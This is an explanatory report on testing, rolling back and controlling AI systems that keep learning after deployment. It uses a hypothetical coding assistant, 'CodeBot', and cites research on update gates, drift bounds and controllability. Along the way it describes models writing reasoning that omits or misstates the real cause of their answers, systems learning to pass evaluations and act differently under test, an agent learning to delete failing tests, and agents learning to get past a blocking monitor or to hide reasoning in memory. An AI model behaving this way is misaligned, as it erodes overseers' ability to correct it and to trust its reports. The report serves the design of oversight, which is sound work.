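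A model can claim to use one type of reasoning while using another. Tan and colleagues told a Llama model to use abduction on a question about whether the city of Missoula is in Montana. It wrote about finding the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but then deduced the answer from a premise that stated it outright. The researchers could raise compliance with the requested type of reasoning by up to 29% by adding a calculated pattern to the model's internal activity. But this sometimes lowered accuracy or made the model fail to put its answer in the required format.

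Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reviews evidence that reading this reasoning is useful in practice and sometimes reveals misconduct, including plans to exploit a reward. But it also cites studies, including one by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models omit information that influenced their answers even when they have no incentive to hide it. For example, a loan model might write that an applicant's debts are too high when the applicant's postcode made the difference. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning is sometimes an after-the-fact justification, although it can still influence the answer.

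Models are also bad at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed constraints on its reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word, only 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for its final answers. This makes it harder for designers to dictate how a model reasons, but it helps them monitor the model, because a model that has little control over its reasoning will be less able to conceal something there. This benefit may not last, as larger models do better on such tests.

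### What the module needs from the rest of the system

A reasoning module gives a designer control only if the system has no other way to reach a conclusion or take an action. If CodeBot's planner forbids deleting tests without approval but CodeBot can also run commands directly, it can delete a test without going through the planner. In the notation used for the loan assistant, the decision should depend on $R(c)$ alone. If the system also uses the documents $x$ directly, some decisions may stay the same when the bank edits $R$. Engineers can look for such a bypass by changing a rule or a concept and checking whether the outcome changes as it should under the rules. Written reasoning often does not provide this control, because a model can reach its answer for reasons that do not appear in the text.

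The reasoning module's inputs also have to keep their meaning while other parts of the system learn. Unless the bank freezes its network, people have to keep checking the network's concepts directly against labelled examples. Checking decisions alone can miss a shortcut, where the network learns the wrong meaning for a concept but every decision stays correct until someone changes a rule.

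## Testing, admitting and reversing updates

Engineers can check an update before any user meets it. An *update gate* is a procedure for testing a proposed update and deciding whether it may go into service. Suppose many of CodeBot's customers use a payments library, and its makers release a new version. The vendor's engineers collect 2,000 corrections in which programmers showed CodeBot how to call it. Training on these corrections produces a *candidate*, a version of CodeBot that is not yet in use. A thorough gate would work like this:

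1. The engineers record where the corrections came from, who approved them, which version of CodeBot the training started from and what the update should change.
2. They apply the update to a copy, while customers go on using the current version.
3. They test the new behaviour. The copy should call the new library correctly, even when a request looks nothing like the corrections.
4. They test old behaviour, such as writing Java, refusing to write malware and stopping when told to.
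5. They compare the results with those of earlier versions, using limits they set in advance.
6. They admit or refuse the candidate. If they admit it, they may give it to a small share of customers first.
7. They keep the old version, with its weights, notes, instructions and settings.
8. They watch the new version in use, and go back to the old one if its results fall past a set limit.

New weights need the full procedure because engineers can judge them only by how CodeBot behaves, while a one-line note about a customer's currency, which a person can read, needs much less.

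Tests can affect what the system learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a system under continuous evaluation may learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safer. The system might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously with testers than with users. Switching off learning in the tested copy helps, but keeping whichever versions pass still selects for versions that are good at passing. Engineers therefore need fresh test cases that look like ordinary requests.

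Parts of this procedure are already standard advice. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024) is identical to the international standard ISO/IEC 5338. It sets out a *continuous validation* process, in which staff check whether a system's inputs have moved away from its training data, measure its performance on updated tests and log the results. If something is wrong, the system can fall back on a safe alternative model. A system that learns with no human involved should also roll back automatically at defined thresholds. The organisation has to choose those thresholds and decide how often to check.

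### A gate tested on simulated robots

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured what a gate catches and the drawbacks of using one. In their main task, two simulated robot arms put a peg into a hole. Four *skill modules*, neural networks that turn sensor readings into movements, take turns controlling the arms. Reinforcement learning keeps retraining the modules, but the part that chooses which module is in control never changes.

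Keeping that part fixed makes a change in behaviour easier to trace, because only a module can have changed. A log of module versions then shows which version was in use at the time. The log does not prove that this version caused the change, since test results also vary by chance and the robot's surroundings may have differed.

The gate runs the candidate and the version in use through 30 fresh test episodes each. If $R$ is the average reward per episode, the gate admits the candidate when

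$$R_{\text{candidate}} \ge 0.9\,R_{\text{current}}$$

The reward gives credit for partial progress. Complete success was so rare that a damaged module and a sound one could both score zero if only complete success counted.

The researchers ran the system four times with different random seeds, for 13 rounds of retraining each. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 they replaced the candidate with a damaged version, which they made by adding random noise to the weights. They compared three policies on these 12 damaged versions:

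| Policy | Damaged versions that entered service | Average fall in reward when one arrived | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 12 of 12 | 14.5% | About one more round of training to recover, and one case with no recovery in the period observed |
| Gate | 0 of 12 | None | Refused 22.5% of undamaged candidates, and needed 60 test episodes per round |
| Admit everything, then roll back if reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds | 12 of 12, of which it reversed 9 | 17.6% | Missed 3 damaged versions |

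The gate's perfect score is not very informative, because the researchers chose noise that would do more damage than the gate tolerates. The damaged versions were 16.0% to 36.4% worse. The 22.5% refusal rate for ordinary updates is more informative, but it averages very different rates of 0%, 0%, 40% and 50% across the four runs. Some of those refusals may have been right, since normal training can also make a module worse, but nobody checked which candidates were real improvements.

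The rollback rule missed three times, all in one run, where reward fell by 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, within the 15% drop the rule allows. Qin and colleagues then added different amounts of noise to the final modules. The rule never triggered on undamaged or mildly damaged modules, and it caught 5 of 12 cases at the second-highest noise level and 11 of 12 at the highest. It also acts only after the bad version is in use, so it makes more sense as a backup to a gate than as a replacement.

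These results come from four runs of one simulated task, and the gate was part of a separate experiment program, not the robot's own software. They are good evidence that a gate has a real downside, but the downside could be quite different for CodeBot.

### What the tests should measure

A safety test in the same study went badly wrong. The researchers built a shield that checked every movement before the robot made it, and they scored the shield by how many safety violations it prevented. On five tasks with one arm, it prevented 98% to 100%. But someone had set a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's workspace, and the shield replaced the whole movement command with zeros on 75% to 100% of steps, depending on the task. The robot barely moved and completed no task with the shield on.

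On most of these tasks the robot had no trained modules and would have failed anyway. On the peg task, the success rate fell from 2% to zero. A gate for CodeBot that counted only harmful answers would have the same flaw, because a version that refused every request would get a perfect score. Qin and colleagues recommend checking that a safety mechanism allows a run that is known to be good before testing it against attacks.

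Engineers should also test the assembled system. In one robot system, each module had trained alone on the whole task, but in use a timer passed control from one module to the next. The arms often got the peg into the hole and then lost it when another module took over. When the system reached the goal, it still held it at the end of the episode only 2.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a single module with the same total amount of training. Letting the module that reached the goal keep control raised the original system's success rate from 3.3% to 26.7%. The fault was in the timed switching, which never changed, so a gate that only compares module versions would not have removed it.

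Written records can be wrong too. According to the project's documentation, each module covered one phase of the task and learning from demonstrations was active. The researchers read the code and found that both statements were false. The record in step 1 should therefore come from logs of what the training program did.

Some tests can only be run some time after an update. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that success on one task shows only that memory helped on that task. A gain counts as continual learning only if it lasts over time, survives interference, can be revised when the world changes, and carries over to new cases. CodeBot might use the new payments library perfectly on the day of the test and lose the skill three updates later, so engineers have to repeat old tests after later updates.

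### Small losses that add up

The robot gate compares each candidate with the version in use. Small losses can therefore accumulate, as they can when training penalizes moving away from the previous version. Suppose CodeBot refuses 95% of harmful test requests at release, and its gate lets each update lower that rate by up to 0.5 percentage points from the previous version. Twenty updates could each lose the full 0.5 points and pass, leaving CodeBot refusing 85%.

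The robot gate's limit is looser, at 10% per update. Ten worst-case updates would leave $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the original reward. The rollback rule has the same weakness, because its reference point also moves. If reward fell by 4% every round, the median of the last three rounds would be the value from two rounds earlier. Reward would have fallen by only $1 - 0.96^2$, or about 8%, since then, so the rule would not trigger a rollback. After twenty rounds the total loss would be 56%. The rules permit these declines, but the researchers did not observe any.

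Tests must therefore compare a candidate with the release version as well as the previous one. If CodeBot's refusal rate may never fall more than 2 points below its rate at release, the gate stops the decline after four worst-case updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar *drift bound*, which would keep a system within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested and trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far.

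This comparison should leave out behaviour that the vendor means to change, such as how CodeBot uses the payments library. If the vendor changes its policy on refusals, someone has to approve a new reference after a full evaluation. Resetting the reference automatically after every update would bring back the original problem.

The forum post *angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests enforcing such a bound while the system is writing. The operator keeps the last pre-deployment version, which people have tested, and measures how far the learning version's word choices have diverged from it. Once the total KL divergence over a piece of work passes a threshold, the tested version takes over the writing. This is only an idea so far, and the learning version could still make a harmful choice while diverging only slightly.

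### How many tests are enough

A gate can only enforce limits that its tests can measure. Suppose the release version of CodeBot complies with 1% of harmful requests, and engineers want to know whether an update has raised this to 3%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (the test's *power*), and they accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists. With $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.03$, the usual approximation for the number of test prompts per version is

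$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 765$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The prompts have to be independent, so twenty rewordings of one request do not count as twenty prompts. A test as short as the robot gate's would be nearly useless here. If CodeBot complied with 3% of harmful requests, a 30-prompt test would have about a 40% chance ($0.97^{30}$) of producing no harmful answers.

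For one shared CodeBot, 765 prompts per update is manageable. But if 10,000 customers each have a personal copy that learns every day, testing every copy daily takes 7.65 million prompts a day. Even if none of the copies had changed, about 500 would show a statistically significant difference each day by chance, and roughly half of those would be apparent rises in harmful compliance. Cutting the false alarms to one a day would take a much stricter significance level and about 2,200 prompts per copy.

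Another reason to compare with the release version is that an accumulated loss takes fewer prompts to detect than the small loss from one update. By the formula, detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 94.5% takes about 31,000 prompts per version, so few vendors would notice the loss from a single update in the earlier illustration. Detecting the total fall from 95% to 85% takes about 140 prompts per version.

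Engineers could save effort by testing only a sample of copies, or only those that have changed most, but they would miss some problems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that interpretability will eventually allow checks that take less work. If researchers knew, say, the 50 internal features that make a model refuse requests, a program could check whether those features were intact after every batch of updates, and perhaps detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. Researchers do not yet have mature methods for tracking such features as a model learns.

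### Testing whole histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that nobody can test every update to a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They propose evaluating *trajectories*, the paths that a system's behaviour takes as it accumulates experience. Evaluators would find out before release how a system's behaviour could develop, and forecast after release how a particular copy's behaviour will develop.

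The first tool is a *sandbox*, a controlled environment in which copies of the system go through long histories. Evaluators could write a history, such as six months of impatient programmers who reject every warning. They could also use simulated users who react to what CodeBot does, or let CodeBot choose its own tasks. Evaluators would regularly switch learning off and test the copy's abilities and tendencies. With enough runs, they could estimate how often ordinary use leads CodeBot to skip tests, and how much effort an attacker would need to make it do so.

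The other tool is a *predictive monitor*, a program that forecasts a copy's later behaviour from its current state and likely next experiences. Sandbox runs would supply the training data, because each one links a state and a series of experiences to the behaviour evaluators measured afterwards. The forecasts should be *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The monitor should also warn when a copy becomes harder to predict. In an early example limited to a single session, Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context.

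*Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) proposes that when monitoring suggests an agent in use is drifting, the operator should make a mirrored copy and expose it to unfamiliar or extreme situations in a sandbox. Its example is a customer-service agent that learns to handle complaints with more empathy and gradually departs from company policy. Testing only suspicious copies would take far fewer resources than testing all of them, but it depends on the monitoring detecting the drift.

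### Why a sandbox may mislead

Pacchiardi and colleagues give two reasons why sandbox runs might be a poor guide to real use. One is that small initial differences may lead to very different outcomes, as they do in chaotic systems such as the weather. Suppose two copies of CodeBot differ by 0.01 on some scale of behaviour, and each update multiplies the difference by 1.5. After 12 updates, they would differ by about 1.3. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about six updates.

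The other reason is that a system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call *attractors*. As an illustration, suppose some of CodeBot's notes favour careful testing and the rest favour shortcuts. For each job it reads three notes at random, follows the majority and writes a new note in the same spirit, and the new notes replace the old ones after each round. If a share $s$ of the notes favours careful testing, the share in the next round is the probability that at least two of the three do:

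$$s_{\text{next}} = 3s^2 - 2s^3$$

A copy that starts at 55% rises above 98% within seven rounds, while one that starts at 45% falls below 2%. If every copy in the sandbox started above 50%, evaluators would see only careful CodeBots and have no sign that a copy could also end up below 2%.

Both problems are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Two copies that start almost alike and then diverge are enough to show sensitivity, and one run that ends in an unexpected state is enough to show that another end state exists. To rule either out, evaluators would need to know about every state the system could reach. An attacker can also search for unusual inputs that push a system into a state ordinary use would rarely reach, and its behaviour may stay bad long after the attack stops.

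### Designing systems that can be forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose ways of learning that avoid these problems. An update rule $F$ is *contractive* if it brings any two states closer together when both receive the same experience $e$:

$$\|F(z, e) - F(z', e)\| \le c\,\|z - z'\|, \qquad c < 1$$

With $c = 0.8$, the difference of 0.01 between two copies shrinks to about 0.0007 after 12 updates. Small errors in measuring a state therefore fade with further updates, and copies with the same history cannot settle in different states.

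But a predictable system may still behave badly. In the earlier drift example, each update took CodeBot a tenth of the remaining way towards full agreement with its programmers. That rule is contractive with $c = 0.9$. Contraction also makes the starting point, including the safety training, matter less with each update, so developers would have to build the behaviour they want into the update rule itself.

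*Gated adaptation* lets a system learn only for as long as its behaviour can be reliably forecast. If a monitor can predict CodeBot's behaviour two weeks ahead, CodeBot could learn for two weeks and then wait for a new evaluation. A *circuit-breaker* pauses or reverses learning when a monitor finds that a copy has become unpredictable or is moving towards a region that evaluators have not explored. Both methods depend on a good monitor. A circuit-breaker that relied on the system's own reports would be weaker, because learning could change those reports.

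When curiosity drives a system's exploration, the system becomes more sensitive to its experiences, but it also reaches situations that sandbox testing would otherwise miss. A system that explores with the goal of avoiding surprise is steadier but may get stuck in a bad end state.

This position paper reports no experiments on any of these designs. Its authors acknowledge that it may be impossible to build a general-purpose learning system without these problems. They recommend starting with today's memory systems to find out how serious the problems are.

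### Partial tests so far

No one appears to have tested the full proposal as of October 2026, but researchers have built parts of it. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Apple that is probably the closest to the proposed sandbox. It runs existing agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, through simulated histories of up to 30 working days. A simulated clock runs normally while the agent works and skips idle time, so a month takes only hours. The software can save and restore both the agent and its memory. It also stores the correct answers where the agent has no permission to read them.

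Jung and colleagues tested ten models, each with ten combinations of agent software and memory, on a 30-day series of office tasks called MetaClaw. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 48.8% of the tasks in Claude Code without memory, 65.0% with Claude Code's own memory and 74.0% with an add-on called GBrain. But the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running in an agent called Hermes, did worse with an add-on called Mem0 (63.3%) than with the built-in memory (71.4%). A vendor that changes only the memory system should therefore put the whole combination through the gate again. These tests measure how well agents do their work, so they would not show whether 30 days of experience had made an agent less willing to refuse.

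Other benchmarks also focus on whether learning helps. *PAST-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents reuse what they saved when they later get tasks of the same kind. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) runs each system five times per task, possibly with the cases in different orders, and averages the results. Averaging gives a fairer score, but an evaluator who cares about trajectories would also want to see how much the five runs differ. An average would not show whether the order of ordinary work determines if CodeBot becomes careful or careless.

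Some researchers have tried to forecast bad behaviour, but only within a single task. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models an agent's progress as an *absorbing Markov chain*, in which a system moves between states with fixed probabilities until it reaches one it cannot leave. Every agent in the experiments eventually committed a safety violation if nobody intervened, and some kinds of task had a point after which a violation was very hard to avoid. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 records of actions from areas such as law and cybersecurity. A model reads only the harmless-looking early steps and has to predict whether the record ends in an unethical act. A monitor for CodeBot would have the harder task of predicting how today's work will change what CodeBot does on a different task next month.

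### What rollback cannot undo

Suppose the update for the payments library also makes CodeBot more willing to delete failing tests. The vendor releases it on Monday, notices the problem on Friday and restores the previous version. The deleted tests are still missing, and customers may have released faulty code in the meantime. Someone has to repair that damage separately, which is much easier if a log records which version of CodeBot took each action. Some actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, may be impossible to reverse.

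What CodeBot learned may also survive outside its weights. During the week it may have written "failing tests in old modules are safe to delete" in a shared memory file, and other agents may have copied the note. If engineers restore only the weights, the restored version will read the note and may act on it. They need to restore the weights and memory together and look for copies outside the system. They also need to keep the week's conversations out of future training data, or the habit could return.

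Even a careful rollback can be incomplete. In the robot experiments, each module kept an internal record of its best past reward, and the program did not rebuild this record after a rollback. The restored module's performance could then be measured against that of a version no longer in use. Qin and colleagues add that an old version may not work as well as it once did, because its surroundings may have changed since it was trained. If a customer has moved all its code to the new payments library, Monday's CodeBot will be less useful to that customer than it was before the move.

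Rollback also discards good lessons. By Friday CodeBot may have learned forty useful things that had nothing to do with deleting tests. If the lessons are stored as notes, engineers can delete the bad ones and keep the rest. If they are in the weights, engineers can load the old version and repeat the later updates without the faulty one, provided they saved the training data. Each repeated update starts from different weights, so it has to go through the gate again. On-policy training makes this harder, because the week's data came from the version the engineers withdrew.

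The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more useful learning a rollback erases. If the fault is minor and the system has learned a lot since, it may be better to keep the new version and train it to correct the fault.

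## What control over a learning system would require

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, but designers often want a new one, such as a CodeBot that knows the new payments library and has stopped deleting failing tests. Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, has an exact test for whether a controller can bring a system to such a state. The test assumes a far simpler system than CodeBot, but it helps show what designers would need to control a real system.

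### Steering disposition through knowledge

Suppose a list of $n$ numbers describes the system state $z$, and each update is linear:

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes on its own, and $B$ describes which parts of it the controller's input $u$ acts on directly. The system is *controllable* if some series of inputs can take it from any state to any other. This is true exactly when the matrix

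$$[\,B,\; AB,\; \dots,\; A^{n-1}B\,]$$

has rank $n$, meaning that its columns point in $n$ independent directions. $B$ holds the directions in which an input moves the state at once, $AB$ the directions in which the same input moves it one update later, and so on.

Let two numbers describe CodeBot: its knowledge $k$, and its disposition $d$, here how careful it is with tests. Engineers can correct its facts but cannot act on its disposition, so $B = (1, 0)$, written as a column. If neither number affects the other, $A$ is the identity matrix and

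$$[\,B,\; AB\,] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank is 1, and no series of factual corrections will ever change $d$. Now suppose that knowledge feeds into disposition with a weight of 0.2, perhaps because CodeBot becomes more careful once it knows what skipped tests have cost the team:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad [\,B,\; AB\,] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

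The rank is 2, so engineers can steer disposition through knowledge, but only awkwardly. To raise $d$ by one unit and return $k$ to its starting value, they have to apply an input of 5 and then one of −5, which leaves CodeBot's knowledge five units off in between. If effort is the sum of the squared inputs, this takes 50 units of effort, compared with 1 for moving knowledge by one unit. With a weight of 0.02, it would take 5,000, although the rank would still be 2.

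Controllability is therefore a matter of degree. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) notes that low controllability typically leads to slow convergence or to inputs that hit their limits. In the CodeBot example, if no single correction can exceed one unit, the change in disposition takes five updates instead of two.

A matching test checks *observability*, which is whether someone can work out the state from measurements. If the measurements are $Cz$, the rows $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ must together have rank $n$. In this example, engineers can act only on CodeBot's knowledge. If they also test only knowledge, $C = (1, 0)$ and $CA = (1, 0)$, so the rank is only 1 and disposition can change without affecting any result. If they test only disposition, $C = (0, 1)$ and $CA = (0.2, 1)$, and the rank is 2. With no new input, they can then calculate knowledge from the change in disposition, as $k_t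 = 5(d_{t+1} - d_t)$. The factor of 5 also multiplies measurement errors, so an error of 0.1 in each reading of $d$ can put the estimate of $k$ off by 1.

### What the rank test leaves out

The equation has no term for experience. Suppose programmers' reactions lower $d$ by 0.1 at every update. To hold $d$ steady, knowledge must raise it by the same amount, so $0.2k = 0.1$ and $k$ must stay at 0.5. Engineers can then keep CodeBot careful only by keeping its knowledge wrong by half a unit. The rank is still 2, because the test checks only whether the state can pass through the target, not whether it can stay there.

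The test also assumes that engineers know $A$, but nobody knows how strongly a given fact affects a real network's disposition. If the true weight were −0.2, an update meant to make CodeBot more careful would make it less careful. Engineers could estimate $A$ from trial updates, but what a network has learned affects how it learns next, so each update may change $A$. Real networks are also nonlinear, so a correction that does nothing in one state may have a large effect in another. A test made near the current state therefore becomes less reliable as the system moves away from it.

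*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines AI systems with authority to change their own parameters, tools or objectives while running. Classical control theory covers fixed controllers, adaptive controllers and systems that switch between modes. The paper proposes a single model of agents' decisions, with conditions for stability.

Control theory can also guide the learning program. In COLD, a method from *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026), the program chooses each update by weighing the error on new material against the growth of a running tally that represents pressure on long-term stability. This regulates forgetting over time instead of leaving it as a side effect of each update. But the program is the controller, and the designer only sets how the two are weighted.

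### Language models as controlled systems

Most formal work on controlling language models holds the weights fixed. The state is then the text in the context, and the control input is a prompt.

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text almost certainly leads the model to it within a limited number of steps. Roughly, a sentence is meaningful if someone could have assembled it from text on the internet. They prove that control over the last few tokens is possible only if changes to the earlier context can produce every possible next token. A stricter condition guarantees such control. Changing one particular token must be able to produce every possible next token, and each choice of that token must produce a different one.

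They argue that well-trained chatbots are controllable in this sense if sentences with the same meaning count as one, but they assume the key property rather than measure it. If they are right, an adversary can also steer a chatbot to any meaningful state, so designers have to add safeguards that keep it away from the bad ones, much as a robot's path planner keeps it away from obstacles.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested how often a short prompt could make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens to place before each passage. They found a prompt that worked over 97% of the time in all three models when the target was the token that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked highest. When they sampled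 targets uniformly from the whole vocabulary, they succeeded for 46% of them with one model, Falcon-7b. A prompt of only four tokens was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

These figures are minimums, because a search can fail even when a working prompt exists. They also cover only a single token of output from models that are now old, and making CodeBot's next word "delete" takes much less control than making it careful for a month.

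Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on control for one *attention layer*, the part of a network in which tokens exchange information. The text already in the context pushes the layer's output partly in directions the controller does not want. If this unwanted part is larger than $\ell\gamma$, no prompt of $\ell$ tokens can cancel it. The number $\gamma$ depends on the weights and the existing text, and it tends to fall as that text gets longer. This suggests that a short instruction from the designer could lose some of its effect as CodeBot's memories fill its context. However, the theorem does not cover the combined layers of a whole model.

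Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask whether users can steer a model over a whole conversation. They count a model as controllable over a range of outcomes if a user can reach all of them from any starting conversation, or in practice from nearly any. Their method needs no access to the inside of the model. It samples user inputs and records the outcomes, after sorting them into $N$ bins. If a bin comes up with probability at least $p$, then $m$ samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. To be sure of finding every such bin, except with probability $\delta$, it is enough that $m \ge N$ and

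$$N(1-p)^m \le \delta$$

With ten bins, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the procedure takes 104 samples for one starting conversation. The method then repeats it from many starting conversations and keeps the outcomes reachable from all of them.

In one test, the user asked for a story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told the model what level it had produced. Without examples, none of three small models could reach the full range within five turns. With five examples, two of them could, but they often overshot the target even though the feedback included the requested and actual levels. Larger models did better, but a Qwen model with 14 billion weights still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random. The ability to reach every outcome therefore gives a user much less control than the ability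 to get the outcome they request. The results also depended heavily on the task, since one of the small models was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request.

Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantee holds only for the chosen inputs, starting conversations and measure of success. Continued learning also changes the model, so engineers would have to re-estimate the controllable range after each update that matters.

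Other work widens the choice of inputs and measurements. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey ways of steering a model through prompts, edits to its weights and changes to its internal activity. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) uses the internal activity to steer a model away from unsafe text while it is writing. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) derives conditions for observability, under which a model's internal states can be worked out from outside. This work gives a fairly clear idea of what a designer would need, though it doesn't amount to a theory of a general-purpose system whose users change it for months.

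### Seven requirements

The published ISO/IEC specification on controllability sets two conditions. The system must be able to show its state to a controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system that can no longer receive or execute instructions is in an "out of control state". These two conditions may be enough for a frozen system. A system that keeps changing must also meet requirements about speed, limits and reversal, and when several parties are involved, there is another requirement about authority. The tests in the right-hand column are proposals and use CodeBot as the example.

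| Requirement | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|
| An observable state | Engineers can list what CodeBot has learned since the last check. When colleagues secretly plant changes in a copy, they find nearly all of them. |
| Control points that reach both knowledge and inference | Engineers can change one chosen fact or one chosen habit. The change holds in new situations, and side effects stay below a set limit. |
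| Bounded change between checks | No permitted series of experiences, including one an attacker designs, moves measured behaviour past a set limit before the next check. |
| Correction faster than drift | Behaviour stays within the limit until a correction takes effect, and the correction moves it back further than drift has moved it. |
| Reversibility | Engineers can restore weights, memories and settings together, and the restored system passes its original tests. Actions that nobody can undo need approval first. |
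| Clear authority | For every control point, everyone knows who may use it, others cannot use it, and a rule settles conflicts. |
| No resistance to correction | CodeBot accepts a halt, an edit or a rollback when this interrupts its task, when it has no sign that anyone is testing it, and after months of learning. |

The two-number example shows why engineers need control points for inference as well as knowledge. If they could also change disposition directly, raising $d$ by one unit would take 1 unit of effort instead of 50, and they would not have to teach CodeBot anything false.

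ISO/IEC recommends that each state last long enough for people to test it, because observation takes time. A CodeBot that updates after every suggestion has no such state unless engineers pause it or test a copy. According to the specification, designers can never list all the states of a deep learning model in advance, so a requirement to observe every state would be impossible to meet. A more realistic aim is to notice any change large enough to matter.

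How large a change has to be before tests notice it also limits how fast a system may learn. Suppose behaviour drifts by up to $v$ per day, tests detect only shifts larger than $s$, engineers test every $T$ days, and a correction takes $c$ days to prepare and apply. A shift that is just too small to notice at one test goes on growing until the next test and then until the correction arrives. The largest shift is therefore

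$$s + v(T + c)$$

Suppose CodeBot's refusal rate can fall by 0.1 percentage points a day, tests can detect a fall of 1 point, engineers test weekly, and a correction takes three days. The rate can then fall by 2 points before the correction is complete. If drift is twice as fast, it can fall by 3 points, and testing daily would only reduce this to 1.8. Faster drift therefore calls for more sensitive tests or slower learning, as well as more frequent tests.

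Authority is partly a technical matter. ISO/IEC distinguishes using a control from transferring it, in which one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. CodeBot's vendor, a customer's administrator and a programmer might all be able to edit the same memory file. If the administrator deletes a note and the programmer's next session writes it again, each has used a control point correctly, but nobody controls the note.

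A control point also attracts people who are not authorised to use it. *Controllable AI* (Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues, 2023) proposes that operators should trust no AI system and instead prepare to detect failures and regain control. It suggests, among other measures, an emergency backdoor for removing a system that is out of control, but acknowledges that most security researchers would consider a backdoor a weakness. An unauthorised person can do more damage with a stronger control, so CodeBot needs to accept corrections from authorised people and refuse them from everyone else.

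A learning system can come to resist correction without any wish to resist. Suppose a second model monitors CodeBot's actions and blocks the suspicious ones. If CodeBot learns from which actions are blocked, it is in effect training to get past the monitor, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out. The post suggests holding back each update until the agent has produced an output that the monitor approves, so that the agent never learns from rejected ones. It also warns that an agent with a memory it can read and write without producing text could reason at length without that reasoning appearing in its output, which would make monitoring its written reasoning much less useful.

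### Does continual learning give designers more control?

The case for learning as a means of control goes roughly like this:

1. Every system in use will meet situations that its designers did not foresee, and will handle some of them badly.
2. If the system can learn in use, designers can correct it soon after someone notices.
3. Such a correction carries over to similar situations, while an extra line in the system's instructions may not.
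4. The system keeps a record of what it has learned, and people can read it.
5. Designers of a learning system can therefore see more and correct more than designers of a frozen one.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The premise about quick correction is also true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because designers can also update a frozen system quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. The designer needs a strong input $u$, which learning from users does not provide.

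The premise that corrections carry over is plausible but unproven. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that quick retraining could fix failures more robustly than the current practice of changing a model's instructions, but it reports no experiment comparing the two. One reason for doubt is that editing a single fact in a model often fails to change what the model says about even the direct consequences of that fact.

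Readable records are probably the best part of the case. If memories are in plain language, a monitor can check what an agent believes as well as what it is doing. The post adds that an agent that remembers its actions could give a better account of them. Some systems remove a model's reasoning from its context once it has answered, so a model later asked to confess a mistake may no longer have the facts. A better account depends on the agent being honest, and both benefits depend on storing memories as text. A frozen model with a memory file would have most of the same advantages.

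The main objection is that users' feedback often reaches the system through the same channel as designers' corrections. Suppose engineers add 1,000 examples that teach CodeBot to leave failing tests in place, and in the same week programmers supply 100,000 reactions that each push the other way 2% as strongly as one of those examples. The programmers' combined push is twice as strong as the engineers'. Engineers can give their own examples more weight or a separate channel, but then the control comes from that arrangement and not from learning itself.

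A shared channel is also harder to guard. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model can inspect the whole training set before training starts, but when an attacker teaches a deployed system one example at a time, a filter has much less data for detecting the attack. A system that learns in use can also pick up dangerous material that developers may have left out of the original training data, such as information on weapons or on how monitoring works.

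A system that learns new skills well may also not learn good conduct equally well, because feedback about conduct can be scarce and biased. When CodeBot learns a programming language, it gets thousands of results every hour showing whether its code runs. When it warns a programmer about a security flaw, it may take a year to become clear whether it was right to do so, and until then the main signal is whether the programmer liked the warning.

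Designers gain control from a system's continued learning if their corrections take priority over what users teach it, if they can read what it has learned, and if what it learns from use is narrow enough to check. Without these conditions, they can easily lose more control than they gain.

### Updating without people

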